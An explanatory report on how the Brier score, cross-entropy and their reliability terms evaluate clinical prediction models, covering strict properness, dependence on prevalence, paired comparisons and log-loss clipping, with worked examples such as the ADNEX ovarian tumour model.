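# The Brier score, cross-entropy and the reliability term as measures of medical probability models

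## What it means to score a predicted risk

The Brier score and cross-entropy measure how good a set of probability forecasts was once the outcomes are known. Medical researchers use them to evaluate clinical prediction models, which are formulas or programs that take facts about a patient, such as age, blood results and scan findings, and estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event, such as a heart attack, within a stated time. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Cross-entropy is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Each score includes a reliability term, which measures the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. How far a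 low reliability term justifies trust in a model's probabilities depends on how the term behaves in samples of realistic size and on which other faults it leaves out.

### Why clinicians use the number itself

The predicted risk, written p, is the probability that a model reports for one patient. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give two British examples in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. General practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. CRASH, a tool for patients admitted to hospital with a head injury, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months. Some models of this kind are logistic regressions and others are neural networks, but their outputs have the same form and are scored by the same methods.

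Clinicians act on the size of a predicted risk, so a yes-or-no prediction, though simpler to check, would discard information they use. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline ties treatment to bands of predicted ten-year risk. According to the American Heart Association, it recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more and considers them reasonable from 3% to just under 5% after a discussion between doctor and patient. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) gives LDL cholesterol goals that also depend on risk, below 70 mg/dL for people at 10% or more and below 100 mg/dL for people between 3% and 10%. These cut-offs only make sense for the equations that produce the risks. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), the new equations, called PREVENT, give estimates about 40 to 50% lower than the older ones, so a cut-off of 3% on the new scale selects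 roughly as many US adults for a conversation about statins as 5% did on the old.

People also disagree about how high a risk should be before it changes treatment. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe 10% as a common threshold for choosing the more extensive operation, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. A model that reported only "operate" or "do not operate" would have applied the same threshold for all of them.

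### One patient, one outcome

A single patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk was correct, because the patient either has the event or does not. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted 20% chance of readmission to hospital within 30 days. Whether or not the patient returns, the prediction could have been right, since a 20% risk allows for both outcomes. Testing it requires a group of patients. If the predictions are correct, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk should return, although chance alone will often produce anything from 12 to 28. Among 10,000 such patients, the observed share should nearly always fall between 19% and 21%.

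Hoessly treats each patient's outcome as the toss of a biased coin, with probability q of the event. This q is the patient's true risk, which is the probability of the event given all the patient information available to the model. Researchers can't observe q directly and know it only in simulations, where they set it themselves.

The phrase "everything the model could know" matters because a person belongs to many groups at once, and the event's frequency differs between them. A 60-year-old woman with an ovarian tumour has one risk among 60-year-olds with such tumours and another among the smaller group whose scans look like hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of Sam, whose risk of dying in the next year depends on which background variables one chooses. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental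 problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. On their account, a predicted risk refers to the subgroup of people with the same predictor values, and two members can have different outcomes without invalidating the prediction. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is a problem, because different prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases and the user can pick one that is calibrated on the sets of interest.

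The dispute is less of a problem for scoring than it seems. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that although nobody can measure an individual probability, anyone with enough data can measure the average outcome in a large group. If the model's average prediction for that group does not match the average outcome, the model is wrong. Data can therefore refute a set of predicted risks but cannot confirm the figure for one patient.

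### Calibration and discrimination

Such a test needs a validation sample, meaning patients with known outcomes whose data the developers did not use to build the model. A model can fit chance patterns in its development data, which makes its score on those data better than it would be on new patients. The validation patients may come from the same population as the development data or, for a harder test, from another hospital or a later period. ADNEX's developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited up to 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The prevalence, meaning the share of patients in a group who have the event, was 49% in this sample.

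Two separate qualities are at stake. Discrimination is the ability to give higher predicted risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called AUROC or AUC. Take every possible pair of one patient with the event and one without, and count the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency: of the patients at a predicted 20%, about 20% have the event. (Statisticians distinguish weaker and stronger versions.)

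A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) imagine dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. The order of the patients stays the same, so the c-statistic stays at 0.91, but a woman whose risk was 80% now has a predicted risk of 0.8%, and no surgeon following the model would offer her the extensive operation. If the model instead gave all 894 women a risk of 49%, calibration would be perfect, because 49% of them have cancer. But the c-statistic would be 0.5, and at a threshold of 10% every woman would get the extensive operation, as she would without a model.

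The first fault also occurs in practice, in a milder form. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation of two cardiovascular models on two million British patients. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. At the 20% threshold then in use, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

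### Scoring rules and strict properness

A scoring rule is a function S(p, y) that takes one predicted risk p and one outcome y and returns a number. Some authors define it so that higher is better. This report follows *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) in treating the score as a penalty, or loss, so lower is better. The evaluator averages the score over all patients.

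Not every plausible penalty will do. Consider a patient with true risk q. The event happens with probability q and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, so the expected score of a report p is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected score than the true risk, p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score, so anyone who wants the lowest expected score has to report the true risk. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, other reports may tie with the truth. If it is improper, some false report has a lower expected score than the truth.

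Mean absolute error, the average distance between p and y, is an improper penalty because it can favour a false report over an honest one. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, an honest report of 30% has an error of 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it does not, so its expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A false report of 0% has an error of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, which gives a lower expected error of 0.30. The table includes other reports for the same patient, and adds the error rate (the share of wrong classifications, with 50% as the cut-off) and the squared error used in the Brier score.

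| Reported risk | Expected absolute error | Expected error rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 30% (true) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 49% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Only the expected squared error is lowest when the predicted risk p equals the true risk q. The expected absolute error is q + (1 − 2q)p, a straight line in p, so its minimum is at one end. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) note in *Properization* that the best report is therefore always 0 when the true risk is below 50% and 1 when it is above. Absolute error targets the median of the outcome, and *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) points out that minimising it can miss the probability even with infinite data. Since most medical events have a risk well under 50% for most patients, a developer who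 chose models by absolute error would tend to favour one that predicts almost no risk for nearly everyone.

Accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is proper at a cut-off of 50% but not strictly proper. Every report from 0% to 49% puts the patient in the same class, so the error rate in the table stays the same, and accuracy does not distinguish a good probability from a bad one on the same side of the cut-off. At other cut-offs accuracy is improper, because a false report can score better than the honest one. If doctors treat at 10%, the honest report of 30% labels the patient high risk, which is correct 30% of the time, while a false report of 5% labels the same patient low risk, which is correct 70% of the time. This explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Brehmer and Gneiting, who have the 50% cut-off in mind, defend the error rate as proper against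 bloggers who denied it. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) list accuracy as improper because they have in mind a clinical threshold, which is rarely 50%.

Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients from a known model, with a prevalence of about 30%, and compared the true risks with ten distorted versions. One version divided every risk under 50% by ten and pushed every risk above 50% most of the way to 100%. This version scored better than the true risks on mean absolute error (0.28 against 0.35) and, at a 10% threshold, on accuracy (74% against 41%). None of the ten distorted versions scored better than the true risks on the Brier score or cross-entropy.

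Real patients gave a similar result. ADNEX had underestimated risk in the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted, so the researchers recalibrated it by adjusting its predicted risks to match the observed frequencies. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, though some improvement was to be expected because they fitted and scored the adjustment on the same women. Accuracy at the 10% threshold nevertheless fell from 79% to 69%, so choosing by accuracy would have meant keeping the model with the worse probabilities. Accuracy fell because recalibration raised the predicted risks and moved many women with benign tumours above the threshold.

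### The expected score and the score on a sample

Strict properness concerns the expected score, which is the average over the whole population of patients like these. A validation study averages the score over only the patients in its sample, so its result is an estimate of the expected score and varies from sample to sample.

In a small sample, a model that predicts the wrong risk can score better by chance than one that predicts the true risk, even though nothing is wrong with the scoring rule. If ten patients each have a true risk of 30%, there is about a 15% chance that no more than one of them will have the event. In that case, a model that gave everyone 10% will have a lower squared error than a model that gave everyone the correct 30%.

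With hundreds of patients, the variation is smaller but still matters. Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and scored a model that predicted each risk exactly. In samples of 300, the median Brier score was 0.167, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190. In samples of 1,000, the range was 0.154 to 0.179. A second model, whose predictions were off by random amounts of up to 20 percentage points, had a median of 0.179 at both sample sizes. The exact model can easily score worse on one group of 300 patients than the second model does on another. Comparing both models on the same patients removes part of this noise, because the same chance outcomes affect both scores.

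Calibration error also has a population value and a sample estimate, but the sample estimate tends to be too high. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the true risks were calibrated by construction, so their calibration error in the population was zero. In samples of 1,000 patients, grouped by similar predicted risk, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency was still about 3 percentage points. Gaps above and below the predicted risk both count as error, so they do not cancel out.

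## The Brier score

The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, where meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, complained that forecasters could often tell which forecast would score well more easily than they could predict the weather. They might then forecast something other than what they expected. Brier proposed grading probability forecasts by their squared error so that forecasters would gain nothing by doing this.

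In the form that medical researchers use, the score for n patients with predicted risks pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A patient with a predicted risk of 80% adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A prediction of 50% adds 0.25 either way. The score ranges from 0, when every prediction is 0% or 100% and correct, to 1, when every prediction is 0% or 100% and wrong.

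### The expected score

For a patient with true risk q, the penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the second part depends on the prediction. It is 0 when p = q and positive for every other p, so only the true risk gives the lowest expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Lower is better because the expected score rises with the squared distance between the predicted risk and the true one. For the patient with a true risk of 30% in the earlier table, a report of 10% therefore had an expected score 0.2² = 0.04 higher than a report of 30%.

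For a group of patients, both parts become averages. If two models predict for the same patients, the one with the lower expected Brier score has predictions closer to the true risks in mean squared distance. Hoessly points out that this is more than strict properness requires. A strictly proper score must give the true risks the best expected score, but it need not rank two wrong models by their distance from the true risks.

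An error of a given size raises the expected Brier score by the same amount in either direction. A prediction that is 10 percentage points too high or too low raises it by 0.01, whatever the true risk. Hoessly gives an example in which many people would disagree with the resulting ranking. A patient has a true risk of 10%, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The expected scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the model that predicts 0% does better. A doctor might well prefer the 25%, because a prediction of 0% rules out something that happens to one in ten such patients.

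The squared distance also mixes different kinds of error, so a low Brier score does not necessarily mean good calibration. Some authors still classify the score as a calibration measure, as does *TRIAGE*, a reporting framework for medical AI. A low score also does not show that using the model would improve decisions. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes this point.

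### Why a perfect model does not score 0

The expected score for a patient with true risk q includes q(1 − q), which no model can remove because it comes from chance in the outcome itself. This lowest possible expected score is 0.25 at a true risk of 50%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at 10%, and it is zero only at 0% and 100%.

If true risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average of q(1 − q) is one sixth, or 0.167, which was also the exact model's median score in Hoessly's simulation. The less accurate model's score of 0.179 also fits the formula, because its random errors added their mean squared size, which was about 0.012 after Hoessly cut off predictions below 0% and above 100%.

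"Perfect" can therefore mean two things. Van Calster and colleagues use it for a model that gives 100% to everyone who has the event and 0% to everyone else. They call such a model utopian, and it scores 0. A model that reports every patient's true risk is perfect in the sense of strict properness, but it can't score 0 if any of those risks lies strictly between 0% and 100%. A patient with such a risk, q, adds (1 − q)² to the sum if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and both are above 0. Hoessly advises readers to treat an observed score of 0 as a likely sign of a misspecified model or a numerical error. Another possible cause is a predictor that already contains the outcome, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis.

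Patients' true risks can affect the Brier score much more than the model's errors do. Hoessly gives the example of a patient with a true risk of 10% and a correct prediction. If only the prediction rises to 20%, the expected score goes up by 0.01. If the true risk and the prediction both rise to 20%, the expected score goes up by 0.07, even though the prediction is still correct. A better model can therefore get a worse Brier score at a hospital where patients' risks are closer to 50%.

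### Dependence on prevalence

A model's Brier score is usually compared with that of a forecast that gives every patient a probability equal to the prevalence, π. Each patient who has the event contributes (1 − π)² and each of the others contributes π². A proportion π of patients have the event, so the average is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%.

When an event is rare, a model can therefore get a low Brier score without any skill. If 1% of patients have the event, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0% scores 0.01. That looks excellent next to the 0.133 scored by ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in a group of women of whom 49% had cancer. But the 0% model scores slightly worse than giving everyone the prevalence, 1%, as their risk, and it would never identify a patient at risk.

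*Risk prediction for individual patients* wrongly gives 0.09 as the maximum, or worst, score at 10% prevalence. A model that gave everyone 50% would score 0.25, and one that gave every patient a 100% probability of the wrong outcome would score 1. A model that reports the true risks has an expected score of π(1 − π) minus the variance of those risks, where π is now the average true risk. Its expected score therefore can't exceed π(1 − π), and it improves on the prevalence-only forecast only to the extent that patients' risks differ.

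The table shows this gain for several groups of patients, and the last column gives it as a share of the prevalence-only score. For smoking and osteoporosis, Hoessly fitted logistic regressions to data from a US national health survey and treated the fitted risks as the true ones. The scores for these two groups, and for the group with risks concentrated around 50%, are medians from the simulations. The remaining figures follow from the formulas.

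| True risks in the group | Prevalence | Score of prevalence-only forecast | Score of the true risks | Gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Concentrated around 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoking | 26% | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.13 |
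| Osteoporosis | 7% | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.17 |

Comparing scores from different sets of patients can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. When Hoessly added 10 percentage points to every osteoporosis risk, the median score rose from 0.054 to 0.064. This faulty osteoporosis model still scored far better than the exact smoking model, which scored 0.168.

Comparing only data sets with similar prevalence, as some researchers recommend, doesn't solve the problem. Four of the groups in the table have a prevalence of 50%, yet their best achievable scores range from 0 to 0.25. A flawless model for patients who all have a true risk of 50% will get a worse score than a mediocre model for patients whose risks vary widely. Descriptions of the patients may suggest whether two groups have similar risks, but nobody can check this directly.

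For the same reason, a score close to π(1 − π) does not prove that a model is useless. The patients may have similar risks, in which case no model could be expected to score much better. Chance can also raise the score. Hoessly simulated samples of 300 patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and in about 6% of the samples the exact model scored worse than the prevalence-only forecast. That forecast has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the prevalence in the same sample, which nobody could have known beforehand.

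In the journal version of the commentary, published in January 2026, Hoessly adds that these cases are probably uncommon among clinical models because they arise mainly in small samples. A review of such models found a median sample size of 1,250, with a quarter of the samples at about 350 or below. Hoessly seems right about the effect of chance, but the argument does not extend to patients with similar risks. In another of Hoessly's simulations, with risks bunched more tightly around 50%, the exact model beat the prevalence-only forecast by a median of 0.022 in samples of both 300 and 1,000. A larger sample would make that small gain easier to detect but would not increase it.

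### The scaled Brier score

Researchers often report the score relative to the prevalence-only forecast:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ prevalence-only score).

The scaled score is 0 for a model that does only as well as reporting the prevalence, negative for one that does worse, and 1 for one that predicts every outcome with certainty. *Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data*, a Canadian study of algorithms for detecting cancer recurrence, describes negative values more loosely as "worse than chance". For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report a scaled score of 0.47, which rose to 0.53 after they recalibrated the model.

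The scaled score is less misleading when an event is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the model that gives everyone a probability of 0% has a Brier score of 0.01 but a scaled score of −0.01, which correctly suggests that the model is useless. Scaling doesn't change how models rank on the same set of patients, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

Scaling does not make scores from different sets of patients comparable, and Hoessly advises against using it for that. The last column of the table gives the scaled score of a model that reports the true risks. Such a model would get 0.33 where risks are spread evenly, 0.17 for osteoporosis and 0.13 for smoking, and no model based on the same information would have a higher expected score. So a scaled score of 0.13 might be the best possible result in one clinic and a poor one in another. *Risk prediction for individual patients*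 notes that neither version of the score has a set value that counts as good.

The formula for the scaled Brier score can also be misread. Both the Canadian study and *Risk prediction for individual patients* write the denominator as mean(p) × (1 − mean(p)). The Canadian study correctly uses p for the proportion of patients who had the event, but *Risk prediction for individual patients* uses a capital P for the predicted risk just before the formula, so a reader could easily use the average predicted risk instead. Suppose the prevalence is 10% and a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone. Its Brier score is 0.10, against 0.09 for the prevalence-only forecast, so its scaled score is −0.11. With the average predicted risk in the denominator, the result would be 1 − 0.10/0.16, or about 0.38, which would make a model that doubles everyone's risk and can't tell patients apart seem to have considerable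 skill.

Van Calster and colleagues treat "Brier skill score" and "index of prediction accuracy" as other names for the scaled Brier score, whereas Hoessly considers the skill score mathematically distinct. Weather forecasters often measure skill against a long-run climate average that they knew in advance, which gives a different denominator than using the frequency in the sample.

### Two versions of the formula

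Brier's original formula, which allows any number of classes, differs slightly from the one medical researchers now use. The evaluator squares the difference between each class's forecast probability and its outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares. With two classes, the probability of no event is 1 − p and its outcome is 1 − y, so the difference has the opposite sign to the event's but the same square. The total is therefore twice the one-probability version and ranges from 0 to 2.

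Brier illustrated the score with ten rain forecasts, on occasions when it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, and giving a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. The medical version of the score halves these figures to 0.095 and 0.21. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 in the medical version, so a reader who missed the difference would think Brier's forecaster did only a little better than that. The correct comparison is between 0.095 and 0.25.

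The sum over classes is still the natural choice when a model predicts more than two outcomes. ADNEX, for example, can divide its risk of malignancy among several types of tumour, and the original formula can score all these probabilities together. A study's prevalence-only score shows which version it used. At a prevalence of 50%, this score is 0.5 when summed over both classes and 0.25 when calculated for one. The scaled score is the same in both versions because the factor of two cancels. For Brier's forecaster it is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 0.55.

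### Comparing two models on the same patients

The floor q(1 − q) depends only on the patients, so it is the same for two models that predict for the same patients. The difference between their expected scores therefore equals the difference between their mean squared distances from the true risks, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Van Calster and colleagues accordingly consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on one data set, and warn against comparing results from different populations.

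Using the same patients also removes much of the noise. For each patient, the evaluator subtracts one model's squared error from the other's:

dᵢ = (pᵢ for model A − yᵢ)² − (pᵢ for model B − yᵢ)².

The average of the dᵢ is the difference between the two Brier scores. If the models give a patient the same risk, dᵢ is 0 whether or not the event happens, so a surprising outcome in that patient doesn't affect the comparison. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n, and the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

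Hoessly's two models for evenly spread risks, one exact and one with random errors, show how much it helps to score both models on the same patients. Hoessly did not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from the set-up of the simulation. The expected difference between the scores is 0.012. If one team scores the exact model on 300 patients and another scores the inaccurate model on 300 different patients, the standard error of the difference is about 0.017, and the inaccurate model will get the better score nearly a quarter of the time. If both models are scored on the same 300 patients, the standard error falls to about 0.005, and this will happen only about 1% of the time. The benefit is greatest when the models mostly agree, as they often do when one is an update of the other.

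When the same patients produce two Brier scores, only an interval for the paired difference leaves out the variation that comes from which patients were in the sample. Separate intervals around each score include it. For ADNEX, the score improved from 0.133 to 0.118 after recalibration, and Van Calster and colleagues give 95% intervals of 0.118 to 0.147 before and 0.106 to 0.131 after. Both scores came from the same 894 women, so the overlap between these intervals does not show that the improvement could easily be chance.

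Evaluators can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two models' Brier scores by bootstrapping, the method Van Calster and colleagues used for their separate intervals. A computer draws 894 women at random from the 894 in the study, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both models on the same new sample, which keeps the scores paired, and records the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Van Calster and colleagues have published each woman's predicted risk and outcome, so anyone can do this calculation for ADNEX.

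A fall of 0.015 is larger than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. It is roughly the square of 0.12, so a model would gain as much if its predictions were 12 percentage points away from every patient's true risk and were all corrected exactly. The researchers also fitted and scored the recalibration on the same women. A paired interval would not correct for that, because it allows only for chance in which patients entered the sample. Researchers would have to score both versions on new patients to find out whether the recalibrated model is better for other women.

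## Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. According to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), the rule goes back to Good, a statistician who proposed it in 1952, two years after Brier's paper. For n patients with predicted risks pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the formula is

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

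Since yᵢ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms is always zero. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the sum if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. A prediction of 50% adds 0.69 either way. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit. The minimum is 0, which a model gets only if it predicts 100% for every patient who has the event and 0% for every patient who does not.

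With several classes, the penalty for each patient is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ(yᵢ),

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is that probability. With two classes, both formulas give the same number, so readers don't have to watch for a factor of two as they do with the Brier score.

### Names and units

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists log loss, binomial loss and binary cross-entropy as names for this score, and statisticians usually call it the mean negative log-likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the whole set of observed outcomes. If the patients are independent, it is the product of the probabilities for the individual outcomes. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign and dividing by n gives cross-entropy. The model with the lowest cross-entropy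 is therefore the one that gave the observed data the highest probability. Developers often fit logistic regressions and neural networks by minimising cross-entropy, which is another reason to calculate it on patients whose data they did not use.

Some researchers report the sum of cross-entropy over patients instead of the mean. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues give a total of 370 before recalibration and 337 after it. One row of their table has 377 instead of 337, which looks like a misprint because it lies outside the accompanying interval of 307 to 368. Dividing by the 894 women gives means of 0.414 and 0.377. Totals grow with the number of patients, so only the means can be compared with other studies. As with the Brier score, such comparisons need caution because the populations may differ.

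The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats and logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Weather forecasters often use bits and call the score "ignorance", as in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*. A probability of 50% for what happened scores 1 bit, 25% scores 2 bits and 12.5% scores 3 bits. Raising e to the power of minus the mean score in nats gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to what happened. ADNEX's mean score of 0.414 nats gives e^−0.414, or 66%, and recalibration raised this to 69%. A few very low probabilities can greatly reduce the geometric mean.

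### The expected score

For a patient with true risk q, the penalty for a prediction p is −ln p with probability q and −ln(1 − p) with probability 1 − q. The expected score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

As with the Brier score, this splits into a part that depends only on the patient and a part that depends on the prediction's error:

expected score = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The entropy of an outcome with true risk q is H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is the expected score of a model that reports the true risk. Entropy is 0.693 nats at a true risk of 50%, 0.500 at 20%, 0.325 at 10% and 0.056 at 1%. It is zero only at 0% and 100%.

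The other part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which is the average extra penalty for reporting p when the true risk is q. It can't be negative. For every positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Applying this to p/q and to (1 − p)/(1 − q) shows that −KL(q‖p) is at most (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, with equality only when p = q. Every false report therefore has a higher expected score than the true risk, so cross-entropy is strictly proper. Lower is better because only the divergence depends on the model. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, derive the same kind of split for all proper scores, and the logarithmic reliability term is the average of such a divergence, with observed frequencies in place of true risks.

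A forecast that gives everyone the prevalence π scores H(π), the counterpart of π(1 − π) for the Brier score. Both fall as the event gets rarer. Statisticians call the scaled version of cross-entropy, 1 − cross-entropy/H(π), McFadden's R-squared. Recalibrating ADNEX raised it from 0.40 to 0.46. Like the scaled Brier score, it does not make results from different sets of patients comparable.

KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) usually differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size differently. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, predictions of 10% and 50% both have an expected Brier score of 0.25, but their expected cross-entropies are 0.764 and 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a prediction of 30%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves in general that when two predictions miss the true risk by the same amount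 in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% has the lower expected cross-entropy.

The difference can be large enough to give the larger error the better score. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a prediction of 1% adds 0.144 nats and a prediction of 30% adds 0.116, although 30% is more than twice as far from the true risk. Cross-entropy also reverses the ranking in Hoessly's example from the previous section, where a prediction of 0% for this patient had a better expected Brier score than a prediction of 25%, because 25% adds only 0.07 nats while 0% adds an infinite number.

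### Penalties for confident errors

The table gives both penalties when the event happens after various predictions.

| Predicted risk | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event occurs, the Brier penalty hardly changes as the predicted probability falls below 1%, because the penalty can't exceed 1. The log penalty rises by 2.3 nats each time the prediction shrinks by a factor of ten. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, compares a Brier penalty of 0.98 with a log penalty of 4.6 for a confident error and recommends log loss where avoiding false confidence matters most.

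*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that the expected extra penalty for a small error in a predicted probability is roughly half the squared error times a factor that depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, this factor is 2 at every true risk. For the log score, it is 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the true risk, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100%. The log score therefore penalizes the same small error twice as much as the Brier score at a true risk of 50%, about 6 times as much at 10% and about 50 times as much at 1%. These ratios alone do not make the log score better at telling models apart, because its random variation also grows when events are rare.

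### Predictions of 0% and clipping

A single patient can make a model's cross-entropy infinite if the model predicts 0% and the event occurs, or predicts 100% and it does not. Strictly speaking, an infinite score is correct, because the model assigned zero probability to what happened. But an infinite score doesn't show how good the model was otherwise, so most software clips the probabilities, replacing very small ones with a floor before taking the logarithm.

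A common floor is 10⁻¹⁵, which gives a loss of 34.5 nats when the observed outcome was assigned a probability at or below the floor. In a sample of 135 cases, one such error adds 34.5/135 = 0.26 to the mean. The same error would add 0.12 with a floor of 10⁻⁷ and 0.05 with a floor of 0.1%. The evaluator or programmer chooses the floor independently of the patient data, so two studies that clip differently can give different scores to identical predictions. A paper that reports cross-entropy should state the floor and how many predictions reached it.

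*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) shows how much very low probabilities can affect log loss. It compares two methods for condensing a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, into a short list of if-then rules, each with a probability. Across 23 datasets, the older method had a mean log loss of 1.90 and the newer one 0.44. Their Brier scores were 0.228 and 0.210, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If probabilities are floored at 10⁻¹⁵, giving the true outcome that floor probability in about 4% of cases would be enough to explain the whole gap in log loss.

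The older method takes a rule's probabilities directly from the training cases that the rule covers. If a rule covers five cases and all belong to one class, that class gets 100% and every other class gets 0%, although five cases are too few to justify such certainty. One standard remedy, the Laplace correction, adds one imaginary case to each class, which in a two-class problem lowers the 100% to 6/7, or 86%. Correcting the model is better than clipping, which changes only the score and leaves the doctor with a prediction of 0%.

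### A rare disease

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and nothing known about them distinguishes those who have it, so each patient's true risk is 1%. A model predicts 0.1% for all of them, a tenth of the true risk.

Its expected Brier score is higher than that of the true risk by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The lowest possible expected score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the error raises it by 0.8%. The expected cross-entropy rises by

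0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.0141 nats.

The lowest possible expected cross-entropy is 0.0560 nats, so the same error raises the expected cross-entropy 25% above this minimum. When rounded to three decimals, the two models' Brier scores are the same, but their cross-entropies clearly differ.

That comparison overstates the advantage because it ignores chance. In a sample of 1,000 such patients, about ten should have the disease. The Brier score ranks the wrong model ahead of the true risks if five or fewer do, which happens about 7% of the time, while cross-entropy does so if three or fewer do, about 1% of the time. Cross-entropy is the more reliable test in this example. The Brier score also ranks the two correctly in most samples, but the difference in scores is so small that readers may dismiss it.

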